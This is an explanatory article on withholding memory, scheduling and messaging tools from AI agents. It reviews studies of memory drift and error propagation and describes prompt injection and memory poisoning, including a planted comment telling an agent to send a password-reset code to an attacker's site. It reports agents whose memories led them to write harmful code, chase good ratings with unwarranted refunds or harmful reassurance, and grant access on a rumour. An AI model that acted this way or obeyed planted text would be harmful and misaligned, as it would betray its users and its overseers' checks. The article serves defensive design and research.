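# Denying AI agents the power to write their own memory, schedule further work and send unattended messages

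## What an agent is and which of its tools have effects after the task ends

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or searching the web, the program carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again until the task is finished. An agent acts through functions called tools. Whoever builds or configures the agent decides which tools it gets, usually based on the task, such as a search tool for a research agent or a file editor for a coding agent. Whatever the task, some designers withhold from certain agents any tool that writes the agent's lasting memory, schedules further work, or sends messages no person has reviewed.

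Most of what an agent does ends with its task, and a mistake affects only the result somebody reads. But a false note in memory, a job that runs every night or an email to a customer continues to have effects after the agent has stopped, and any of them can shape what a later agent does. "Self-modifying capabilities" is a convenient name for the memory, scheduling and messaging tools, though it fits messaging only loosely.

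### The agent loop

Suppose a baker has an AI assistant go through her inbox at seven each morning and leave her a short summary. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works, and the baker's assistant would work the same way. The program around the model first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a description of every available tool, some facts about the environment, and the request itself. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a finished reply or a request for a tool call, such as listing the messages that came in since yesterday. The program runs the call, appends the result to the prompt and sends it all back to the model. The model might next request to open the message from the flour mill, and then to search for the mill's last invoice. This can go on for hundreds of calls, until the model returns a reply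 with no tool call. That reply is the summary, and it ends the run, which is one execution of an agent from its starting prompt to its end.

The model only produces text. The program makes any change to the inbox by executing a call, so a designer can have the program block calls. The simplest way to do this is with a deny list, a list of tools that the program won't run for an agent, whatever the model outputs.

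Bolin points out that an agent's output includes more than its closing message, and that a coding agent's main output is often the code it has written or changed on the user's machine. The closing message is a report on the work, and it can be wrong. Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, part of the documentation for the agent program Hermes Agent, warns that some models, especially small ones, generate a promise to remember something but never call the memory tool, so nothing is saved.

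An agent chooses its sequence of tool calls as it works. Anthropic uses this to distinguish agents from workflows, in which ordinary code fixes the path and the model fills in the steps. A workflow for the baker would summarise every new message in the same way each day, while an agent may skip the newsletters, open an attachment and follow a link in it. Its designer cannot predict which actions it will take, but can say which ones its tools allow.

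### Memory, schedules, subagents and messages

A run starts with only its prompt, so information from earlier runs is available only if some text carries over. That text is usually persistent memory, which the program stores outside the model and loads into later runs. Hermes keeps two small memory files, one of up to 2,200 characters for the agent's notes on its work and surroundings and one of up to 1,375 characters for a profile of the user. It loads both into the prompt when a session starts, and that part of the prompt then stays fixed. A note saved during a session reaches the disk at once but does not appear in the prompt until the next session, so memory writes are useful almost entirely to later runs. When a file is full, the tool returns an error and the agent has to merge or drop entries to make room. Researchers use the term "consolidation" for this kind of rewriting, which turns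 past runs and old notes into shorter, more general notes.

A scheduled job, which programmers usually call a cron job, is an instruction to start a run later or repeatedly. Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)* gives the example of a user who asks, in plain words, for a news summary at nine every morning. The agent turns the request into a stored prompt and a time. A scheduler checks the list of jobs once a minute. It opens a fresh session for each job that is due, runs the stored prompt to completion and delivers the final reply to the chosen chat. The baker set up her seven o'clock run this way, with a single request, and it starts without anyone typing anything.

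If the emails include a sixty-page tender document, the agent may hand it to a subagent, a second agent that it starts to do part of its work. In Hermes, according to Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation*, the subagent begins with an empty conversation. It gets the goal and background that the parent agent wrote and any project instruction files, and only its final summary enters the parent's prompt.

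The agent may also email the mill about a late delivery. The email is an unattended message if nobody reads it before it goes out, but not if the agent leaves a draft that the baker reads and sends.

The agent does all this while reading text from strangers, which exposes it to prompt injection. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes how an attacker embeds instructions in material the agent is likely to come across, such as a web page, to override what the agent was meant to do. The attack is possible because the program appends whatever the agent reads to the same prompt that holds its instructions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for a product that OpenAI has since withdrawn, gives the example of an agent that is checking a user's calendar and recent emails to find a restaurant when it comes across a planted comment telling it to fetch a password-reset code from the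 user's mailbox and send it to a malicious website. An inbox assistant is even more exposed, because anyone who knows the baker's address can send it text.

### Effects that end and effects that continue

When an agent opens a message, searches the inbox or adds up invoices in a scratch folder, it changes little beyond the model's prompt, provided no later run loads the folder's contents. If the agent misreads an invoice, this morning's summary is wrong, but tomorrow's run starts from a clean prompt and rereads the invoice if it needs it.

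The distinction is not perfectly sharp. A request for a web page can carry private data to whoever runs the site, and OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes an optional setting that limits browsing to cached content for that reason. Hermes also keeps past sessions in a searchable database, so even a run that only reads things leaves a raw log, the unedited record of what happened. But a later run has to search for that log, and it finds the original messages there rather than an earlier run's conclusion about them.

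The withheld tools (memory, scheduling and messaging) differ from other tools with permanent effects because their effects can become the input, or the cause, of further runs. Designers also guard tools whose effects are merely permanent, such as a payment tool that an agent could use to buy goods nobody wanted.

A memory saved in one run can directly affect the next. Suppose the agent misreads an out-of-office reply on Tuesday and saves a note that the mill has closed. On Wednesday, the note is in the agent's prompt before it opens any email. The agent no longer has Tuesday's reply, so it sees nothing that contradicts the note. It may leave the mill's invoice out of the summary and save a second note about finding a new supplier. This is the beginning of drift, in which a memory gradually departs from the evidence. Researchers have measured drift in memories that models rewrite for themselves.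 Nous Research warns users against pointing two agents at one memory for a similar reason. Each agent loads what the other has saved, and the entries compound into a state that neither the agents nor the user wrote.

A schedule determines whether later runs happen at all. In the documentation for OpenClaw, another agent program, *Tool and agent permissions* lists the scheduling tool among the sensitive ones and notes that its jobs "keep running after the original chat/task ends". If the baker's agent schedules an hourly check for the mill's answer on Tuesday morning, with no end date, the check will have run about a hundred times by Saturday noon. Each run can do whatever its own tools allow.

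A message has effects outside the system. Once the mill has read a request for forty sacks and loaded a lorry, the baker can't call the lorry back by wiping the agent's memory and cancelling its jobs. A message may also affect the agent's later runs. If the mill replies, tomorrow's run reads the reply as new mail, and the agent is then dealing with a situation it helped to make. Hermes users can create this kind of loop deliberately with a delivery option called Bot Chat, which posts a scheduled run's output to an agent as an incoming message for it to read and act on. Nous Research has had to allow for replies to ordinary deliveries too. When a user replies to a scheduled report, Hermes by default marks the quoted report as an old one so that the model does not mistake its action items for new requests.

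Calling messaging self-modification is still a stretch. A memory write changes what later runs read, and a schedule changes when they start, and neither needs anyone else's help. An email changes what a person believes or what another agent has in its prompt, but it doesn't change the agent that sent it. It affects a later run of that agent only if somebody responds. A wrong price in an email harms the customer even if the agent never runs again. Messaging belongs in the group because its effects outlast the run and may steer another one, but it is less closely connected to memory and scheduling than they are to each other.

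### Least privilege and the fixed denial

Under the security principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access that its task requires. OpenAI advised users of ChatGPT agent to enable only the apps that the current task needed, and to avoid open-ended prompts such as "Check my email and handle everything". OpenClaw likewise advises operators to deny an agent the tool that starts subagents unless the agent needs to delegate. On this principle, the baker's morning run may read mail and do very little else. It gets no payment tool, command line or send tool, because a summary requires none of them.

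Least privilege and the fixed denial give different results when the task changes. Suppose she wants the morning run to answer anyone who asks about opening hours. The task now needs a send tool, so least privilege allows one. The fixed denial still doesn't, so the run drafts the replies and she sends them herself. If she wants it to learn which senders matter, it can suggest a line for its memory in the summary, and she can decide whether to save it. If it should look again at noon, she schedules the second job herself. The fixed denial withholds these three kinds of tool even when the task needs them. This is a real drawback, since the replies would have been harmless on most mornings, and anyone who defends the rule has to justify it.

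The surrounding software can make up for some of what is lost when an agent is denied a tool. A scheduled run in Hermes ends with a reply, as any run does, and the program delivers that reply to the destination in the job's settings. The baker gets her summary even though the run never had a tool for sending messages.

Denying an agent a power is also different from training it to ask before using that power. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to seek confirmation before sending an email or completing a purchase. In the company's tests, the agent asked in 91.0% of the cases where it should have, a figure OpenAI considered an underestimate, and in 99.9% of cases involving high-stakes communications. This safeguard depends on the model's behaviour, whereas an approval gate uses software to hold every outgoing message until a person accepts or refuses it. The rule allows such a gate, because a message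 that a person has read and accepted is no longer unattended.

### Which agents the rule covers

Designers usually withhold memory, scheduling and messaging tools, whatever the task, from agents that work out of a person's sight or among strangers' text, such as subagents, scheduled runs, and agents that read web pages, public chats or incoming mail. The main agent, which the user talks to directly, often keeps them. Nous Research's *Features Overview* presents lasting memory and scheduling as standard features of Hermes and describes subagents as having "restricted toolsets". Nous Research specifies elsewhere that these toolsets exclude the memory, scheduling and messaging tools by default. The main agent writes to its memory freely unless the user turns on an approval setting. Scheduled runs have no scheduling tool unless an operator restores it, so the seven o'clock job that the baker's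 chat assistant creates cannot schedule another job.

OpenClaw recommends that any agent handling untrusted content be denied, by default, the tools for scheduling, starting other agents and sending messages to other agents' sessions. A personal agent may have full access. The recommendation doesn't cover memory tools or ordinary messaging to people. The same document includes a sample configuration for a public-facing agent that blocks scheduling but allows messaging over Telegram and Discord. The sample also allows session tools that the general advice would deny.

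ChatGPT agent came close to having all three restrictions. When OpenAI launched it in July 2025, memory was off for every task, users made a finished task repeat by clicking a clock icon, and the agent needed the confirmation described above before sending emails. However, OpenAI said it left memory off because an injected instruction might extract private data from it. That risk comes from the agent reading memory, and would exist even if the agent never wrote a false note.

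The agent mode in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, went further and could neither read nor write a user's ChatGPT memories, according to a help page that the developer Simon Willison quoted in October 2025. (OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave 9 August 2026 as the date Atlas would stop working.) Lockdown Mode, the setting with cached browsing, also has fixed restrictions, but they are meant to stop data from getting out, so OpenAI disables agent mode and live browsing in it and leaves memory unchanged.

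## How errors build up when an agent rewrites its own memory

The baker's agent damaged its memory in one step when it saved a false note that the mill had closed. A memory can also go wrong when every note starts out true and nobody has planted a false one. Many agents rewrite their notes as new experience comes in, and a rewrite can drop a detail or add a rule that the evidence doesn't support. The next rewrite starts from the altered text. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes mild spicy food. One rewrite shortens this to "likes spicy food", a later one changes it to "loves very spicy food", and the agent ends up suggesting ghost pepper wings.

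### The consolidation loop

Suppose the agent has noted that the mill delivers on Saturdays if it receives the order by noon on Thursday. At the end of the day, the program sends the model all the existing notes and the raw log of the latest run, and asks for an updated set. The program saves the model's output as fact, replacing the old notes. The next evening, it repeats the process with those new notes and another day's log. If one version keeps the Saturday delivery but omits the Thursday deadline, later versions will probably omit it too, because the deadline is no longer in the notes and probably isn't in the new log either.

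*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed tests of this loop covered here. On a web page of the same name, Zhang, the first author, offers an explanation of why the loop loses information. According to Zhang, the model produces each new note by sampling text that is likely given what it has just read, and nothing forces the note to match the log. Specific details, such as a colour or a container, are the hardest to predict from the rest of the note, so they are the most likely to disappear. After enough passes, the notes resemble the model's prediction of a good lesson. The experiments didn't test this interpretation separately, but it fits what happened to the notes.

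Notes can also gain authority as rewriting makes them less specific. In ExpeL, one of the memory systems that Zhang and colleagues examined, the model votes for rules it finds useful. The top rule in one memory began with 28 votes and gave specific advice about using one object to examine another. After 200 updates it had 99 votes and recommended actions "that directly advance the current subgoal", advice that applies to almost any task. Each edit by the model added to the count, which never reset even when an edit changed what the rule was about.

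Lam and colleagues call this kind of loss semantic drift, in which repeated summarising strips out nuance until the memory no longer matches the facts. Losing the baker's Thursday deadline would be an example. They also describe two other kinds of drift. In procedural drift, the agent reinforces a poor way of working, such as a convoluted workaround for a simple request. The baker's agent might begin opening every attachment twice because one file had once failed to load. In goal drift, biases in the memory move the agent's behaviour away from its original instructions. The agent might leave complaints out of the summary because the baker had thanked it for cheerful summaries.

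### A small loss at each rewrite

A simple calculation shows how quickly a condition such as the Thursday deadline could disappear. The numbers are only an illustration and don't come from an experiment. Suppose the condition has a probability of 0.98 of surviving any one rewrite. Its probability of surviving *n* rewrites is then 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times:

P(*n*) = 0.98ⁿ

This gives a probability of about 0.82 that the condition is still present after 10 rewrites, and 0.36 after 50. From the 35th rewrite onwards, the condition is more likely to be gone than present. An agent that rewrites its notes every night would reach that point in five weeks.

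Suppose somebody compares the notes with the raw log after every tenth rewrite and restores whatever is missing. The probability returns to 1 at each check, so it never falls below 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, however long the agent runs.

The calculation assumes that every rewrite carries the same risk regardless of earlier ones, that a lost condition never comes back by itself, that the log is complete and correct, and that each check finds and repairs every loss. Real memories would break all of these assumptions to some extent. For example, if the baker forgets the deadline, orders late and is refused by the mill, the new log will contain the deadline, which may then return to the notes. If each check caught only half of the losses, the probability that the condition is still in the notes would eventually fall to about 0.69 before each check. The result also depends heavily on the assumed probability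 that a condition survives a single rewrite. If that were 0.95, the probability of it surviving 50 unchecked rewrites would be only 0.08, and perfect checks would keep the figure above about 0.60. The model covers only the loss of true conditions, but rewrites can also introduce false rules.

Lam and colleagues prove a more general version, assuming that each rewrite adds at most a fixed amount of error, ε. After *T* rewrites the error can reach *T* × ε, but if the system reconciles its notes with an unalterable log every *N* rewrites, the error stays within about *N* × ε, plus any error the repair leaves behind. They measure error by converting the notes and the true record into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculating how far apart the lists are. By this measure, "likes spicy food" and "likes mild spicy food" might be nearly identical, although the difference matters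 to the person eating. The paper is conceptual and contains no experiments, so it doesn't measure how large the error per rewrite is in practice.

### Usefulness rises and then falls

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a memory built this way helps an agent do its tasks. The standard benchmarks they used included ALFWorld (household chores in a text-based simulation), ScienceWorld (simple science experiments), WebShop (a simulated online shop) and AppWorld (tasks carried out through everyday apps). They also built ARC-AGI Stream, a supply of puzzles in which the model sees pairs of coloured grids and must write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Every puzzle belongs to one of six known families, so the researchers could see when a note mixed up lessons from different families.

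In many of the tests, the raw logs recorded successful runs or came with correct solutions, so poor experience could not explain a poor memory. The researchers had the model consolidate the same logs into notes on different schedules: all in one pass, one task type at a time, or in small batches with the notes updated after each batch. An agent in everyday use has to work in batches, because its experience arrives a little at a time. On ALFWorld, scores were between 17 and 38 percentage points lower with notes written in batches than with notes written from the whole collection at once. Separating the task types helped, and the decline was faster when batches mixed them.

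The memory helped at first. On WebShop, a method called Agent Workflow Memory gave a success rate of 0.64 after processing 8 example runs, compared with 0.20 for the same model without memory. By 128 examples, this had fallen to 0.20. On ScienceWorld, where each update covered four runs, scores peaked around the 20th update and declined until the 100th, sometimes falling below the score without memory. A developer who tested either agent early on would have correctly concluded that memory improved it.

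### Failing at puzzles it had already solved

The best-known result in the paper concerns 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. The researchers put them through the consolidation loop with the correct solutions attached, then asked the model to solve them again. Zhang and colleagues write in the abstract that GPT-5.4 then "fails on 54%" of them, but in the body of the paper accuracy falls from 100% to 54%, a failure rate of about 46%. Zhang's web page contains both versions. The abstract evidently reports the success rate as the failure rate, because the paper's chart shows accuracy at 52.6%, or 10 of the 19 puzzles, by the tenth round.

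Even the correct figure probably overstates the damage. The researchers chose puzzles that the model had already solved, which guaranteed a perfect starting score, but a model that usually solves a puzzle will sometimes miss it on another attempt. In the original run, accuracy stayed at or near 100% with notes written in a single pass. Over ten repeats of the experiment, accuracy averaged 70.0% with single-pass notes and 55.8% with notes updated after each puzzle. Repeated updating therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 points more than a single pass did in the repeats, compared with more than 40 points in the original run.

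A larger test on 33 puzzles gives a better estimate. GPT-5.4 solved them in 58.5% of attempts without memory, 55.1% after one pass of consolidation and 38.5% after ten. The average fell only slightly after the first pass, but results on individual puzzles changed much more. Without memory, the model solved every puzzle at least once in ten runs. With the notes from the first pass, it never solved 11 of them, so it must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The memory seems to have made some puzzles easier while preventing the model from solving others. After ten passes, the model never solved 13 puzzles and solved the other 20 only about 64% of the time.

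### What goes wrong in the notes

Zhang and colleagues identify three ways in which the notes fail. In one, which they call misgrouping, the model combines experiences that don't belong together. One note for puzzles about objects inside a frame included instructions from two other puzzle families, to compare shapes and to copy a marker's colour. No puzzle in the set followed the combined rule. The model could tell the families apart when it was free to keep raw logs, though it saw 568 examples before its collection covered all six families. When it had to write a lesson after every batch, it often merged them.

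A lesson can also lose the conditions under which it applies and then interfere with other tasks. A note from ScienceWorld recommended a lighter, fire or oven for changing the state of a substance, which is bad advice for freezing something. To test for interference, the researchers ran an agent through 15 ScienceWorld tasks, either with one growing memory or with a fresh memory for each task. The agent finished 203 points behind with the growing memory, where overgeneralised notes, as judged by a model, built up about five times as fast.

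The third failure, overfitting, occurs when the experience is too narrow. After repeated practice on one family of puzzles, the model still solved exact copies but did badly on slight variations. Rewriting can also make a narrow lesson too vague to use. Zhang traces one note through 50 rewrites by GPT-5-mini. The first version was an instruction to find the objects with the greatest size. The last referred to the maximum of "a derived per-object numeric attribute" without naming size as the attribute, which made the lesson almost useless.

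A bad note can override a model's correct judgement. Without memory, GPT-5.4 passed all ten tests of one puzzle by keeping only the largest object in the grid. With memory, it followed a stored lesson about keeping the most common shape and passed two. Deleting one faulty workflow from a WebShop agent's memory raised the success rate, because the workflow had led the agent to click through page after page of results instead of buying anything.

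### Which part of the update does the damage

Zhang and colleagues separated the loop's operations by restricting what GPT-5.4 could see or do during an update. In each version, the model processed the same puzzles one at a time and had to write notes after each. The table gives its accuracy after 400 updates.

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2 |
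| Only add notes, with the old ones visible | 50.0 |
| Add and delete notes, but not rewrite them | 64.0 |
| Only add notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Keep raw logs, with no consolidation | 76.6 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that rewriting notes in place is the most damaging part, but its measured effect was about the same as that of old notes influencing new ones. Removing only the ability to rewrite raised accuracy by 20.8 points, from 43.2% to 64.0%. Hiding the old notes from a model that could only add new ones raised it by 20.0 points, from 50.0% to 70.0%. The lowest and highest of these accuracy figures are averages of ten runs, but the other two appear to come from single runs on 50 puzzles, which makes small differences unreliable. Hiding old notes also didn't help when the model processed eight puzzles at a time. It isn't practical either, because a model that can't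 see its notes keeps writing duplicates until the notes no longer fit in the prompt.

Accuracy was lower than with raw logs even when the old notes were hidden and nothing was rewritten. The first summary of an experience already loses some information, so the simple calculation is too optimistic in treating the original note as complete.

Deleting notes did much less harm than rewriting them, which suggests that an agent in Hermes with a full memory file should usually drop entries rather than merge them. But the notes were lessons about solving puzzles, and the result may differ for a short file of facts about a user.

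### Keeping the logs instead

If consolidation causes the damage, an alternative is to keep the raw logs and show them to the model as examples. Zhang and colleagues compared three arrangements on ARC-AGI Stream. In the first, the model had to turn every batch into lessons and lost the raw logs. In the second, it could keep a log, delete it or turn it into a lesson. In the third, it could only keep or delete logs.

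The agents that only kept or deleted logs did as well as or better than those with a free choice. An agent from the free-choice group was no more accurate with only its lessons than with no memory, while its logs alone provided almost all of the benefit of its memory.

The evidence that free choice is better than forced consolidation is weaker. Zhang and colleagues write in the abstract that free choice doubled accuracy, but their ten-run averages for GPT-5.4 after 400 updates show no consistent advantage. Free choice scored higher with one puzzle per update (49.0% against 43.2%), but lower with eight (39.8% against 47.8%) and slightly lower with 32 (55.4% against 59.0%). All six scores were above the 38.6% that the model got with no memory, so even forced consolidation helped somewhat in this test. With raw logs containing the correct programs, the agent scored 76.6%, and its accuracy did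 not decline over time.

An agent with an ordinary memory tool is much like the free-choice group, since it decides for itself what to write and when to rewrite it. These results give little reason to trust that discretion. They also suggest that denying only rewrites, rather than all control over memory, could prevent much of the drift. An agent that can save or discard exact records, but can't rewrite them, still controls part of its memory and avoids most of the damage that Zhang and colleagues measured.

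Logs also did well on the standard benchmarks. Over four repeats on ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded at 51.6% of tasks without memory and 91.1% with all the logs. Three methods that consolidate logs into lessons gave between 57.1% and 75.3%. The results on AppWorld were more mixed. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best with lessons from a method called ACE, at 74%, compared with 68% without memory and 66% with all the logs. In these comparisons, a model had summarised each log once, so the logs weren't entirely raw, but it had never merged one log with another.

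Keeping logs can't be the whole answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that logs keep accumulating and that an agent needs some abstraction to apply old experience to new kinds of problems. Logs from everyday use also contain mistakes, unlike the correct solutions in the puzzle tests.

### Copying old mistakes

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that store each task with their own answer and later retrieve similar tasks as examples. The agents don't rewrite these records, so the content can't drift through repeated summarising. The researchers tested an agent that answers questions about health records, one that plans routes for a self-driving car and one that identifies attacks on networks of connected devices. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini.

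The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's answer tended to resemble the stored answer, whether or not the stored answer was right. If the agent copied a wrong answer and saved it, the mistake was then in memory twice and was more likely to come up again. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation.

One experiment compared a fixed set of examples with three ways of adding new ones. The agent could save everything, save what a language model judged to be good, or save only what passed a strict check. The strict check stood in for a human reviewer and compared each answer with the known correct one.

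| What the agent saved | Health records, accuracy (%) | Driving, success rate (%) | Network attacks, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Answers a model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Answers that passed the strict check | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

In all three cases, strict selection was the best policy and saving everything was worse than saving nothing, though the latter difference was negligible for network attacks. Saving only what a model approved helped a great deal with health records but was worse than a fixed memory for driving, so a model's approval is an unreliable substitute for knowing the right answer.

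To confirm that stored mistakes were responsible, Xiong and colleagues retrieved the same past driving tasks but replaced the agent's stored answers with correct ones. Performance improved immediately. The gap then widened for agents that saved everything or relied on a model's approval. With strict selection, the agent started behind the version with correct answers but overtook it after about 2,000 tasks.

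The method of judging examples also mattered for deletion. Some stored examples looked relevant but didn't help. Deleting examples with a poor record raised accuracy on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7% when the strict check was used to identify them, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when a model's judgement was used instead.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues found that agents learn better from accurate logs than from the lessons a model writes from them. Xiong and colleagues found that agents learn mistakes from inaccurate logs. An unedited log preserves what happened, so somebody can use it to check a suspicious note, even when the run it records is a poor example for the agent to follow.

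### When the agent becomes less safe

A memory can also make an agent less safe, even if the agent remains good at its job. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large model from Alibaba. The agent worked on ordinary software repairs for three rounds and drew strategies from its runs. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code, with those strategies in its prompt. Before it had any memory, the agent refused 99.4% of the requests and carried out 0.6%. With the strategies, it refused 54.4% and carried out 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, it neither refused nor produced code that counted as a successful attack.

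Nobody had trained the agent on harmful material or planted anything in its memory. The strategies came from fixing software, and advice on how to complete coding tasks may have made the model more inclined to complete any coding task. The experiment compares the final memory only with no memory, so it doesn't separate the effect of repeated distillation from that of having a page of coding advice in the prompt. Either way, an accuracy test wouldn't reveal the change to the person running the agent.

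Shao and colleagues also tested agents whose memories linked certain actions to praise. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback they had received, and gave them to seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In more than 60% of cases, leading models chose actions that had earned good feedback but harmed the user or the business. Without the memories, no model did so in any case. In one medical case, where reassurance had earned good feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, the results show how strongly a skewed memory can influence a model, but not how often agents develop such memories on their own.

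A warning in the prompt helped in both experiments. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent that its memories were for reference only and that it had to decide for itself, refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9% and successful attacks fell from 20.6% to 13.1%. Zhang and colleagues used software to search for a better prompt for a model whose memory had been through ten rounds of consolidation. The best prompt instructed the model to treat a stored strategy as a tentative hint, and it raised accuracy from 47.9% to 66.3%. Neither warning undid all the damage, and an agent that relies less on its notes also benefits less from the good ones.

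### Gradual decline and sudden collapse

Some memories get worse slowly. Zhang and colleagues took ten useful notes that GPT-5.4 had written for ALFWorld and had GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, rewrite them 200 times. They tested the memory on 48 tasks with three sizes of another model, Qwen3.5. The largest completed 41 tasks with the original notes and 22 with the final ones, compared with 19 without memory. The two smaller models improved to 35 tasks each over the first 20 rewrites but ended at 15 and 16, compared with 15 without memory. By the end, 21 of the 38 notes began with the same instruction to light objects with a desk lamp, which was relevant to only 8 of the 48 tasks. Useful advice about the difference between heating and cooling had disappeared. The decline would probably have been less steep if a stronger model had rewritten the notes.

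In another run, the same small model merged all 50 notes in its memory into one general procedure for every kind of task at update 169, losing most of their content. The number of tasks completed fell from 37 to 24 for the largest Qwen model and by 6 and 10 for the smaller ones, though all three still did better than without memory. The small model began to build up its notes again at the next update.

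Safety can also collapse suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with Qwen2.5-72B and gave the agent ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. This was a single simulation with only ten requests per test, so it shows that such a collapse is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is.

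Sudden changes are a problem for any safeguard that relies on periodic checks. The calculation with a check after every tenth rewrite assumes that little is lost between checks, but one bad update can affect nine more runs before anyone looks. A program could easily flag a memory that shrinks from 50 notes to one. The refund would be harder to catch, because a high rating from a satisfied customer looks like the kind of experience an agent should learn from.

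### Newer models

Many of these results come from models that are weaker than the current best. Xiong and colleagues relied mostly on GPT-4o-mini, and the models that Shao and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier. Zhang and colleagues ran their main puzzle experiments on GPT-5.4, but they also used OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, to give newer models full control over their own memory, including the ability to inspect, revise and delete notes. The table shows these newer models' accuracy on 50 puzzles.

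| Model | No memory (%) | Best result (%) | After 400 updates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four models improved at first and then declined. Two ended below their score without memory, one returned to it, and Claude Sonnet 5 kept 8 points of its 18-point gain. Some of the decline is expected in any noisy series of results, because the researchers picked the peak after seeing the results. GPT-5.5's peak was only one puzzle above its starting score. But chance is a less convincing explanation for the declines of GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which each lost 11 puzzles from their peak.

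A better model doesn't always reduce the problem. On WebShop, Claude Sonnet 5's performance fell less than GPT-5.4-mini's with each of seven published memory systems, and didn't fall at all with one of them, LangMem. On AppWorld, GPT-5.4-mini fell 50 points with ACE and Claude Sonnet 5 fell 10, but with Mem0, GPT-5.4-mini fell 6 points and Claude Sonnet 5 fell 20.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the models were just struggling with long prompts. Adding up to about 790,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) of unrelated puzzles lowered accuracy by less than 4 points. They tested Claude Opus 5, the strongest model in the paper on these puzzles, only with extra puzzles that came with solutions. It scored 87.6% with the shorter prompt and 86.0% with the longer one. That suggests Opus 5 can make good use of a very large collection of worked examples, but it doesn't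 show whether it could rewrite its own notes 400 times without spoiling them.

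## How unverified and planted content persists in agent memory

An agent's notes can become inaccurate through repeated rewriting, but they can also be unreliable from the start because the agent saved something unchecked or planted by an outsider. An ordinary prompt injection works only while the planted text is in the agent's prompt. If the agent copies that text into its memory, the program loads it into later runs without further action by the attacker. Security researchers call this memory poisoning. An honest mistake can persist in the same way.

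### From a hedged email to a flat permission

Suppose a clerk at the mill ends an email to the baker with "I think Tom can probably approve orders while you're away." Tom is the baker's nephew, who helps in the shop on Saturdays. The agent uses its memory tool to save a note that Tom can approve orders. The note leaves out the time limit and the fact that the clerk was guessing.

Two weeks later, Tom emails the mill to raise the order from forty sacks to sixty, and copies the baker. The morning run has the note in its prompt, next to the baker's own instructions. It treats the change as approved and leaves it out of the summary. The clerk's email is no longer in the prompt, so nothing there shows that the permission was a guess.

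Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways text gets into an agent's memory. The agent may follow an explicit instruction to remember something, or save whatever seems to fit a standing policy, such as one to keep relevant information. The program may have the model summarise a session when the prompt fills up or the session ends. Some agents turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. In every case, the model can't reliably tell the user's words from text in emails and web pages, and the software typically stores the result without checking it.

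### How a guess becomes a fact

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested this loss of doubt with an agent that controls access to a computer system. The agent could grant a request, deny it or refer it to a person. A fictional employee, Alice, had only viewer access, but somebody had casually mentioned that she was now an administrator. Kwon fed five wordings of this remark to two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, which use a language model to extract facts from conversations. Both turned every wording into a flat statement that Alice was an administrator. A store that saved messages word for word kept the tentative phrasing. With mem0's version in memory, agents built on each of five models granted every request that an administrator was allowed to make.

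Kwon put different versions of the false claim directly into the prompt to find out what the agents were responding to. The table shows the percentage of requests that each agent wrongly granted. This percentage could not exceed 81% because of the mix of requests in the test.

| Wording of the claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
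| Flat statement | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Flat, attributed to a user | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| Flat, with a forged official source | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| "Probably" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| "Rumor has it" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Naming the source made little difference except with Haiku, but hedging the claim could greatly reduce the number of requests granted. With "reportedly", though, four of the models granted as many requests as with a flat statement, and Llama granted 68%. In a further test, GPT-5.4 wrongly granted only 5% of requests when the claim was worded as hearsay, so stronger models may handle such wording better.

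The problem can also arise when the remark was once true. In another experiment, Alice had been an administrator but had since lost the role. If the conversation included the correction, both products updated their notes and Claude Sonnet 4.6 granted no improper requests. If the change happened outside the conversation, the old fact stayed in memory and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. Each product was tested with only 16 requests, and Kwon constructed all the scenarios, so the figures don't indicate how often this happens in ordinary use.

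### Good and bad memories together

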